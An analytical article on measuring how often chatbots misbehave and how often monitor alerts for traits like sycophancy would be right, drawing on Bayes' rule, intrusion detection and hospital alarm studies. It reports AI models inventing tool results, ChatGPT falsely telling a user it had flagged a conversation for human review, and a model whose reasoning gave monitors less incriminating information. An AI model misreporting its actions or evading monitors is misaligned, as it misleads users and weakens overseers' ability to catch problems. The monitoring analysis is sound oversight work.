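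Newer models can be worse in some respects. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns, while false claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

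They also tried to forecast a new model's rates before release. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded it. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 198 false tool results per 100,000 turns, close to the 207 observed after release. But it predicted only 127 fabricated facts, when the actual figure was 322. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would not change. In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in eight. An operator could use such a forecast as a first estimate, but would need to measure the rates again after release.

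Anthropic reports that, in a stress test, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The researchers chose conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as though it had written the earlier replies itself. The result is good evidence of improvement under pressure, but it doesn't mean that the rate in live use fell from 25% to 12.5%.

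Tests built from difficult prompts give especially poor estimates of base rates. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content for 21% of OpenAI's hard harassment prompts but in only 0.063% of live turns, a rate about 330 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The same caution applies to the hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra, which uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

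Severity can make almost as large a difference to the rate. In coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-6 Astra's minor misbehaviour was more than 200 times as common as its serious misbehaviour. Those tasks are a poor guide to consumer chat, but an operator of trait alerts would also have to decide how bad a reply must be before it counts.

### Cases concentrated in a few conversations

Over nearly a month of conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. With his permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks eventually tried to report the episode through the chatbot. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had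 flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. The conversations therefore contained false claims about the model's own actions as well as flattery.

Adler also ran some of the messages through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. The published accounts don't compare these figures with ordinary conversations, and agreement is often harmless, so some of the 85% may be normal for a chatbot. Because Brooks's case drew attention for going so badly, it can't show how common such episodes are, but it does show that one person can receive hundreds or thousands of problematic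 replies.

An average rate doesn't show how sycophancy is spread across users. Suppose 100,000 replies are divided equally among 1,000 users, and 1% of the replies are sycophantic. Every user might get one sycophantic reply, or 12 users might get sycophancy in about 85% of their replies while the other 988 get none. An alert system would serve these two populations very differently, because in the second, any alert shown to those 988 users would be false.

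Clustering also makes it hard to convert a rate per conversation into a rate per reply. If every guidance conversation in Anthropic's sample had ten replies, sycophancy in 9% of conversations could mean anything from 0.9% of replies, if it appeared once in each affected conversation, to 9%, if it appeared in every reply of those conversations.

The sampling method also affects measured rates, because the worst-affected users may be among the heaviest users. Futurism describes a Stanford-led study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. Anthropic's filter for unique users would greatly reduce the weight of such people. Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on a random sample of turns, which weights users by how many messages they send.

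### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A measured rate mixes real cases with the classifier's mistakes. If the true rate is π, the classifier's sensitivity is Se and its false-positive rate is F, the share of replies it flags is

p = π·Se + (1 − π)·F

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

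π = (p − F) / (Se − F)

OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies. OpenAI estimated the monitor's sensitivity at 84% but did not publish its false-positive rate. If that rate was 1%, the true rate of deception was (2.1 − 1) / (84 − 1), or about 1.3%, and nearly half of the flags were false. The true rate would be 2.5% with no false positives and about 0.12% with a false-positive rate of 2%, a roughly twentyfold difference.

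OpenAI published a precision (another name for PPV) of 81%, measured on an internal test set. That figure depends on how many of the test conversations were deceptive. If half were, the false-positive rate in the test was about 20%. The rate on live traffic must have been far lower, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of replies. Either the test set contained few deceptive conversations or its honest ones were unusually hard to judge.

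The difference between two models' rates is less sensitive to the monitor's false-positive rate than the rates themselves are. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies, 2.7 percentage points more than for GPT-5 Thinking. Correcting for the monitor's errors widens that gap to between 3.2 and 3.3 points for any false-positive rate from 0 to 2%. The ratio is much less stable. o3's corrected rate is 3.5 times GPT-5 Thinking's if the false-positive rate is 1%, and 28 times if it is 2%.

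These comparisons assume that the monitor makes errors at the same rates on both models, which may not be true for the newest ones. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relied on the models' chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely to contain incriminating information. If a monitor's sensitivity halves, the measured rate can fall by almost half without any change in behaviour. Lower sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Astra also did better on tests of its actions.

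Error rates may also vary by topic. A grader looking for pushback could mislabel respect for someone's faith as sycophancy, which might explain part of the 38% figure for spirituality.

When a behaviour is very rare, false positives can account for every flagged case. A false-positive rate of about 0.005% would produce all 5.2 flags per 100,000 turns for reinforcing delusions. OpenAI says the top severity level of its coding monitor, reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, has only triggered by mistake or in artificial tests.

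### What developers' own counts can establish

Developers' counts are good evidence of which topics have the most problems and whether a behaviour became much more or less common, provided the company kept the same grader. They also give a rough idea of scale, but they are much weaker evidence of absolute rates and can't be used to rank companies. Anthropic's 9% covers whole conversations about personal decisions, while OpenAI's 2.1% covers single replies on all subjects, so the difference isn't evidence that Claude is less honest.

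Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Some of the people excluded may use chatbots quite differently. Both companies also used their own models as graders, which may miss the same problems as the models they grade.

Outsiders usually can't check the results. Georgetown Law criticised OpenAI for giving few details of how it identified problematic exchanges in an earlier count, and for not committing to regular updates. Williams and colleagues were more open. They registered their predictions and scoring rules before looking at the results, and later disclosed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. The mistake made their method look better, and a reader without access to OpenAI's data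 would have had little chance of noticing it.

Independent researchers can partly substitute public conversations for a company's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. An outside group could use the same method to estimate how often a current model flatters its users, but it would have to build and validate its own sycophancy grader.

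## Calculating how many alerts would be right

An operator who knows a trait's base rate and a monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate can calculate what share of alerts will be correct. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alert when the trait is present into the chance that the trait is present when there is an alert. If π is the base rate, Se the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, then correct alerts occur in a share π·Se of all conversations and false alerts in a share (1 − π)·F, so

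PPV = π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)·F)

### Counting in whole conversations

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for personal guidance, and 9% of the conversations contain sycophancy, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate flags 81 of the 90 sycophantic conversations and 91 of the other 910. That makes 172 alerts, of which 47% are right.

The table repeats the count for two other base rates, 25% and 0.5%. The first is Anthropic's figure for conversations about relationships, and the second is roughly the minimum for all of Claude's traffic. One row uses a false-positive rate of 34%, which was the average for probes detecting faulty tool calls in 70-billion-parameter models when they had to catch 90% of errors.

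| Base rate | False-positive rate | Correct alerts per 1,000 | False alerts per 1,000 | PPV | Sycophancy among unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 225 | 75 | 75% | 3.6% |
| 9% | 10% | 81 | 91 | 47% | 1.1% |
| 9% | 34% | 81 | 309 | 21% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% | 0.06% |

Half the alerts are right when the false-positive rate F equals π·Se / (1 − π), where π is the base rate and Se is the sensitivity. With 90% sensitivity, F is 30% for relationship conversations, 8.9% for guidance conversations overall and 0.45% for all traffic. For half its alerts to be right, a monitor that ran on every conversation would therefore need a false-positive rate about a twentieth of the rate needed for guidance conversations alone.

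Better sensitivity would raise the monitor's PPV only slightly. If it caught all 90 sycophantic conversations instead of 81, its PPV would rise from 47% to 50%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise PPV from 47% to 64%.

Working in odds is often easier. Before any alert, the odds of sycophancy in a guidance conversation are 9 to 91. An alert multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, Se/F, which is 9 for this monitor, giving 81 to 91. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculated the ratios that courts would need from software that flags defendants as likely to commit violence before trial. At a 10% base rate, a flag needs a ratio of 9 to be right half the time and 81 to be right nine times in ten. At a 1% base rate, the required ratios are 99 and 891. Pollanen estimates that current court tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

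Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores leaves these ratios unchanged as long as the scores stay in the same order. An operator could rescale a sycophancy monitor's scores so that 0.47 meant a 47% chance of sycophancy. The displayed scores would be more accurate, but the monitor would be no better at distinguishing sycophantic answers from honest ones.

Benchmarks hide the problem because so many of their test cases are positive. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of software that detects when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the detectors they trained had an AUROC of 0.879. About 80% of its alerts would be right on a test set that was half attacks, but only 7.6% would be right at an attack rate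 of 2%.

The 7.6% PPV also depended on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult. As that share varied, PPV ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, or from about 25 to 8 false alerts for each correct one. For sycophancy, the difficult cases would include deserved praise and agreement with a user who is right. An operator whose users write good essays could therefore see a much lower PPV than one whose users write bad essays, even with the same monitor and threshold.

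Thresholds can also produce more false alarms in use than they were calibrated to allow. In one of Gao's tests, on agents exposed to planted instructions, thresholds intended to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce an excess as large as even the smallest of these less than 0.2% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the PPV in the guidance example drops from 47% to 31%.

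### Intrusion detection and collision warnings

People who design alarms already know this problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every break-in, two thirds of its alarms are right at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are right at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a detection rate of 70% and the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are right.

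Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise break-ins, limits what such a system can do. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He based his estimate of how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate on studies of plant control, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Later measurements support his arithmetic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

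*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made the same argument about cars. Developers had built sensitive collision alarms with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that most warnings would still be false.

Base rates are more favorable for trait alerts than for either. The 0.5% base rate is 250 times Axelsson's, and the 9% rate is 4,500 times his. A false-positive rate that would make an intrusion detector useless could be acceptable for a sycophancy alert, at least in conversations where sycophancy is common.

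Axelsson also pointed out that when an event is rare, the absence of an alert is nearly always correct. With sycophancy in 0.5% of conversations, 99.94% of the unflagged ones in the table are free of it, which is only slightly higher than the 99.5% for all conversations.

### Alerts per user per week

How often alerts would interrupt a user depends partly on how much people use the chatbot, which PPV doesn't measure. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by OpenAI and academic economists, reports that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025 and sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. That is about 25 messages per person per week. Usage has probably changed since, and it varies enormously between people.

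If a conversation contains five messages (a guess that keeps the arithmetic simple), the average user has five conversations a week. With the example monitor and a base rate of 0.5% across all conversations, this user would see a false alert about every two weeks and a correct one about every 44 weeks. Someone who used the chatbot only for personal guidance, where the base rate is 9%, would see false alerts nearly as often, but a correct one every two and a half weeks.

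Users would see more false alerts if the monitor judged every reply separately. At a false-positive rate of 10% per reply, the average user would see about two and a half a week. At 1%, they would see about one a month. A person who sends 100 messages a day would see seven false alerts a week at 1% and 70 at 10%.

An operator could reduce the burden by showing alerts only where the trait is common. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, or about one message per person every two weeks. If a quarter of the replies to those messages were sycophantic, the average user would see an alert roughly every seven weeks, and three in four alerts would be right. This estimate is optimistic because the 25% figure comes from whole conversations with a different chatbot, and the rate per reply is probably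 lower. The operator would also miss most sycophancy, because relationships accounted for only about a third of the sycophantic guidance conversations in Anthropic's data.

### Repeated looks

False alerts add up when a monitor checks every reply. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate, Gao's formula for independent errors gives an 18% chance of at least one false alert in a harmless 20-turn conversation. Monitoring six traits means 120 checks, which raises the chance to 70%. Keeping it at 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.043% per check, or one in 2,300.

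If errors cluster, as they probably do, monitoring six traits still produces an average of 1.2 false alerts per conversation, but fewer conversations contain any.

Suppose the monitor fires on a fifth of the turns in 5% of harmless conversations, because they share some feature such as a very warm tone, and never fires in the rest. The false-positive rate is still 1% per turn, but only 4.9% of 20-turn conversations contain a false alert, instead of 18%. Those conversations have about four false alerts each.

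For a fixed false-alert rate per look, positive dependence makes at least one false alert less likely than the independent formula predicts, as the example shows, but makes several false alerts together more likely. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, wrongly states that it makes at least one false alert more likely.

Waiting for more than one flag before showing an alert prevents most false alerts caused by random errors, but few of those caused by systematic errors. If the monitor requires two flagged turns out of 20 and errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations with a false alert falls from 18% to 1.7%. In the warm-tone example, it only falls from 4.9% to 4.7%, because a conversation that triggers one false flag nearly always triggers another.

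Waiting for several flagged tokens in a row can also let a monitor flag more of the tokens that come before a failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested monitors that needed 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens before raising an alarm. Requiring a longer run filtered out isolated false flags, so the researchers could lower the threshold without exceeding a 5% false-alarm limit. The first alarm came no earlier, though, because the monitor had to wait for the run to finish. A banner over a chatbot's reply may therefore appear after the user has read the answer.

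Operators can also avoid the independence assumption by using Gao's method, which sets the threshold from the highest score in each harmless case. For a chatbot, each case would be a whole conversation, so operators would need at least 59 harmless conversations, whereas certifying a rate of 0.043% per look would take about 7,000 independent looks.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let A be the cost of a false alert, including the time a user spends checking a sound answer and any good advice they reject as a result. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alert would have prevented. If the chance that an answer is sycophantic is q, then staying silent has an expected cost of q·M and showing an alert has an expected cost of (1 − q)·A. The alert is worth showing when the first is larger, which is when

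q > A / (A + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, the operator should show an alert whenever the chance of sycophancy is above 10%.

To see how this affects the alerts, we can assume that lowering the threshold moves the example monitor along a smooth curve through 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Along this curve, the odds of flagging a sycophantic conversation are always 81 times the odds of flagging a harmless one. The table gives the best point on the curve for a 9% base rate.

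| Cost of a miss, in false alerts | Show an alert above | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct and false alerts per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 2.3% | 59 and 21 | 74% |
| 5 | 17% | 85% | 6.7% | 77 and 61 | 56% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 93% | 14.6% | 84 and 133 | 39% |

The PPV is higher than the cut-off in every row because most flagged conversations are well above the cut-off. The right PPV varies by product. An operator who thinks a miss is 20 times worse than a false alert should accept that most alerts will be wrong.

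Nobody knows precisely how harmful a miss is compared with a false alert, but a rough estimate works fairly well. If the operator assumes that a miss is as harmful as five false alerts and the true figure is 20, the total harm is about 28% higher than with the best threshold. The increase is the same if the operator assumes 20 and the true figure is five. In the first case, the total harm is still less than a fifth of what it would be with no alerts, provided users act on the alerts they see.

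Uncertainty about how much harm a miss does should usually lower the threshold. Suppose a miss is equally likely to do 2 or 50 times as much harm as a false alert. The average is 26, so the operator should show an alert when the probability of a problem is above 1/27, or 3.7%. Averaging the thresholds for the two cases, 33% and 2%, would give about 18%, which is too high because it gives too little weight to the more harmful misses.

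Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong goal. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a month of daily warnings about an event that happens one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. A false-alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, but 23% was best for limiting unusually bad months. On Stephenson's curve, that change raises the share of events caught from about 48% to 75%. An operator worried mostly about cases like that of Allan Brooks, who spent weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged, would have a similar reason to accept more false alerts. But Stephenson assumes that events are independent, and the replies in such a conversation clearly depend on one another.

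The calculations so far assume that users respond to every alert. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, asked what happens if they don't, starting with Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and losing three sheep to a wolf at $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings might then have been false, but the villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

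Roulston and Smith then assume that fewer people respond as the threshold falls and false alarms become more common. In one case, protection cost 1% of the potential loss, so the usual rule would be to warn at a 1% probability. In their model, only about 40% of people would respond to warnings at that threshold. Raising the threshold to about 30% increased the response to nearly 80% and cut the expected cost by more than half.

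The benefit was much smaller in other conditions. Adjusting the threshold made little difference when protection cost half of the potential loss. It gained less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, because few forecasts would then exceed a high threshold. A sycophancy monitor with few high-confidence cases might well be in that position. Roulston and Smith also assumed how users' response rate varies with the threshold rather than measuring it, so their model shows that the effect can matter but not how large it would be. Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms give a better idea of its size.

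Operators who cap false alerts instead of weighing their harm against the harm of missed problems can end up with a monitor that never fires. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that warn when an AI agent is about to fail. With a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, 25 of 48 runs raised no alert on any test case, so they produced no false alerts but also caught no failures. The monitors sorted cases into a small number of risk levels, and so many successful cases reached the highest level that alerting on that level alone would have exceeded the limit.

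### Adding a second check

A second check can raise PPV greatly. Suppose another monitor, also with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, reviews the 172 alerts from the guidance example, and the interface shows a warning only if both monitors agree. If their errors are independent, 73 of the 81 correct alerts and nine of the 91 false ones remain. PPV rises from 47% to 89%, while overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. At the 0.5% base rate for general traffic, PPV rises from 4% to 29%, so most warnings would still be wrong.

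The benefit depends on how many of the first monitor's false alerts the second one rejects. If the second monitor confirmed half of the false alerts instead of a tenth, PPV would be 62%. If it confirmed all of them and still rejected a tenth of the correct ones, PPV would be 44%, slightly worse than with no second check.

Two monitors will probably share some errors. If they were trained on the same labels, they can learn the same mistakes, and both may fail to distinguish warmth from flattery. A language model that reviews the reply has different weaknesses from a probe, but it may too rarely flag the kind of answer it would have given itself.

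*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting AI-generated images that combined five scores. Three came from versions of the same detector and prepared images in the same way, so when one failed to produce a score, all three did. With four of the five scores missing and the remaining one pointing to a real photograph, the system reported a 99.85% chance that the image was AI-generated. Requiring scores from at least two different detector designs prevented the observed failures. These scores were missing rather than wrong, but similar detectors that return wrong scores shouldn't be counted as separate opinions either.

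How the checks are combined matters as much as how many there are. If either of the two independent monitors could trigger a warning, sensitivity in the guidance example would rise to 99%, but the false-positive rate would rise to 19% and PPV would fall to 34%. Singh and colleagues used this kind of rule in an early version and found that it made the system only as precise as its "most trigger-happy member".

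To predict the effect of a second check, an operator needs the check's false-positive rate on harmless replies that the first monitor has flagged. The check's false-positive rate on ordinary replies could be much lower, so using that rate could make the combined system look more accurate than it is.

### Better models, worse alerts

If a developer makes a model less sycophantic but doesn't change the monitor, a larger share of alerts will be wrong. Halving the base rate in guidance conversations from 9% to 4.5% halves the correct alerts per 1,000 conversations, from 81 to about 40. False alerts rise slightly, from 91 to about 96, because there are more harmless conversations to flag. PPV falls from 47% to 30%. Halving the base rate again lowers it to 17%.

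*Why better operators receive worse warnings* describes the same effect in people who run industrial processes. Skilled operators prevent more of the events that should trigger a warning, so the warnings they get are less likely to be right. An experiment with a process control task confirmed this. With a chatbot, the developer makes the improvements instead of the person who sees the warnings, so users may not know why the alerts have become less reliable.

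To keep PPV at 47% after the first halving, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10% to 4.8% without losing sensitivity. That may be difficult, because the sycophancy that remains after training is probably subtler than what training removed. A tighter threshold would lower sensitivity, and if it fell far enough, the alert may no longer be worth showing.

The alert's PPV falls because the model has improved and gives users half as many sycophantic answers. An operator who still relied on the original PPV would overestimate the share of alerts that are right.

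### When checking is cheap

A low PPV can be acceptable if checking an answer is easy and missing a bad one could do a lot of harm. People leave the building for fire alarms even though the alarms are usually false, and many would gladly take two minutes to get a second opinion before putting their savings into a restaurant.

Stephenson's analysis shows when this argument works. Let C be the cost of a check and L the loss from a bad answer that the user doesn't check. If checks always work, following the alerts is better than never checking when PPV is greater than C/L. A check is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 47% of the loss when PPV is 47%, or less than about 4% of the loss when PPV is 4%.

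Alerts also don't help when C/L is below the share of unflagged answers that are bad, because users should then check every answer. The example monitor is therefore useful when C/L is between 1.1% and 47% for guidance conversations, and between 0.06% and 4.3% for general traffic.

In guidance conversations, a user who followed every alert would make about two checks for each sycophantic conversation found. With a false-positive rate of 34%, it would be about five, and on general traffic about 23. At two minutes each, 23 checks would take more than three quarters of an hour. That would be well worth the time if it saved someone's pension, but not if it corrected some excessive praise for a birthday poem.

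The calculation also assumes that a check reveals the problem. A driver can test a collision warning by looking at the road, but a chatbot user has no equally direct way to tell whether advice is flattering. Asking the same chatbot whether it meant what it said may just produce more agreement. If checks expose only half of the bad answers, the PPV needed to make an alert worthwhile doubles.

Another option is to have the model do the checking. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied monitors that flag a step in a model's reasoning and prompt it to reconsider. When the model actively rethought the flagged step, a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve overall accuracy, although the break-even point varied considerably between models. These problems had right answers, and a sycophantic model might not reconsider its advice as well. But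 a false alarm would only use some computing time and perhaps make the answer worse, without distracting the user. A monitor with a PPV of 30% might therefore be more useful for prompting the model to revise its answer than for showing the user a warning.

If the operator does show the banner, a miss will still harm some users more than others. Roulston and Smith favour giving people probabilities for this reason, since a plain warning relies on the forecaster's guess about what each person stands to lose. The operator could state in the banner that about half of such warnings are right, so that someone with their savings at stake could decide differently from someone who wants feedback on a poem. The operator would have to measure that figure separately for different topics and again after each model update, because "about half" would be badly wrong at a base rate of 0.5%.

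## Records of bedside alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt for decades with alerts that are mostly wrong or unnecessary. Researchers have counted the alarms from bedside monitors, checked them against recordings of the patient, and filmed nurses to measure how long they take to respond.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes bedside monitors that measure vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when one stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Their software also checks the heart's electrical signal for abnormal rhythms. Minor alarms appear only as text on the screen, while the most serious, such as those for a stopped heart, sound until someone silences them. Brushing teeth can set off a false alarm, because the movement creates electrical noise that resembles a dangerous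 rhythm.

### False alarms and non-actionable alarms

An alarm is false if the reading is wrong, for example if the monitor shows a stopped heart while the heart is beating normally. An alarm is non-actionable if nobody needs to do anything about it, even when the reading is right.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured both problems at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition. They called it actionable if it was valid and either led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have but didn't because staff missed or misread it.

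| Unit and type of alarm | Number | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, all types | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Intensive care, blood oxygen | 197 | 82.7% | 38.6% |
| Intensive care, heart rate | 194 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| General ward, all types | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| General ward, heart rate | 266 | 87.2% | 0.0% |

Heart-rate alarms were very accurate but almost never needed a response. Where possible, the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, so these results may not be typical of the hospital.

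A trait alert could also be right without giving the user anything to do. It might correctly warn about excessive praise for a birthday poem, or about advice the user had already decided to check. Both count as correct alerts when PPV is calculated. In the Philadelphia intensive care unit, only 17% of valid alarms were actionable. In the earlier example of personal guidance, 47% of alerts were right. If 17% of those gave the user a reason to act, about 8% of all alerts would be useful.

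The proportion for chatbots could be very different. A more accurate probe would produce fewer false alerts, but to avoid non-actionable ones, the operator would also need to know what the user plans to do with the answer.

### Counts from intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients had 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

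Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms. They had seven electrical traces from each patient and often other signals. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure hadn't dropped. When pairs of reviewers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% of them.

They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. The rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat. They reviewed only about one alarm for every 30 that were audible, so the 88.8% doesn't describe hospital alarms in general. They also reviewed only alarms that had occurred, so they couldn't count the emergencies the monitors missed.

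One patient accounted for 45% of the reviewed alarms. This patient's heart signal was weak in most traces, so the monitor missed beats, although one trace was strong enough for the monitor to detect them. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Another patient had 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Staff could have raised the limit or changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but did neither. A trait monitor with the same threshold for everyone could similarly overwhelm a user with alerts if their ordinary conversations score just above it.

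Even among accurate alarms, few may need treatment. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 502 were true. One patient had 334 of these, and an implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. A nurse who ignored all 3,861 alarms would have been right 99.7% of the time, but would have missed 12 life-threatening events in six patients, five of whom died.

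### Why published percentages disagree

Articles about alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after too many unnecessary alarms, often say that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. Both the range and the kind of alarm counted vary between articles. *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* describes 72% to 99% of intensive care alarms as "false-positive", while *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives the same range for alarms that are "nonactionable or clinically irrelevant". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* says 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* says 85% to 99% are "false or clinically insignificant".

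In the Philadelphia intensive care unit, 87% of alarms were non-actionable but only 24% were invalid, so calling every non-actionable alarm false would overstate the share of false alarms more than threefold.

Paine, Goel and colleagues reviewed 24 observational studies in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards and 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. In Bonafide's study, the only one of a children's ward, it was 1%. Paine and colleagues did not calculate an average because the studies' methods differed too much. Some studies covered only one kind of alarm, and often a single person decided which alarms were actionable.

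Studies also define action differently. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) excludes examining the patient or changing the alarm limits, whereas Bonafide and colleagues count a consultation at the bedside. An operator of trait alerts would also have to choose a definition. Almost any alert that a user takes seriously is actionable if rereading an answer counts as action, but far fewer are if only changing a decision counts.

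Recent papers still support the broad claim that most intensive care alarms need no action. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 23% were actionable. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, published in August 2026, cites a non-actionable rate of more than 80%. The evidence for a particular percentage of false alarms is much weaker, because the percentage varies so much with the type of alarm and the unit.

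### Do nurses slow down?

In 2010, a patient at a prominent American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. But one death can't show how often alarms go unheard or whether earlier false alarms were the cause.

Bonafide and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence by filming 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm occurred with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

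| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | Ward, modelled response time | Ward, observed median | Ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

From the lowest group to the highest, modelled response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. But on the ward, nurses answered half the alarms in the highest group within 8.3 minutes, faster than in either other group. The slowdown came from a minority of very long waits. The researchers chose the cut-off of 80 to represent the top 5% of patients, which may have been only one or two of the 20 children in each unit. A nurse who had good reason to think one child was safe could account for much of the difference.

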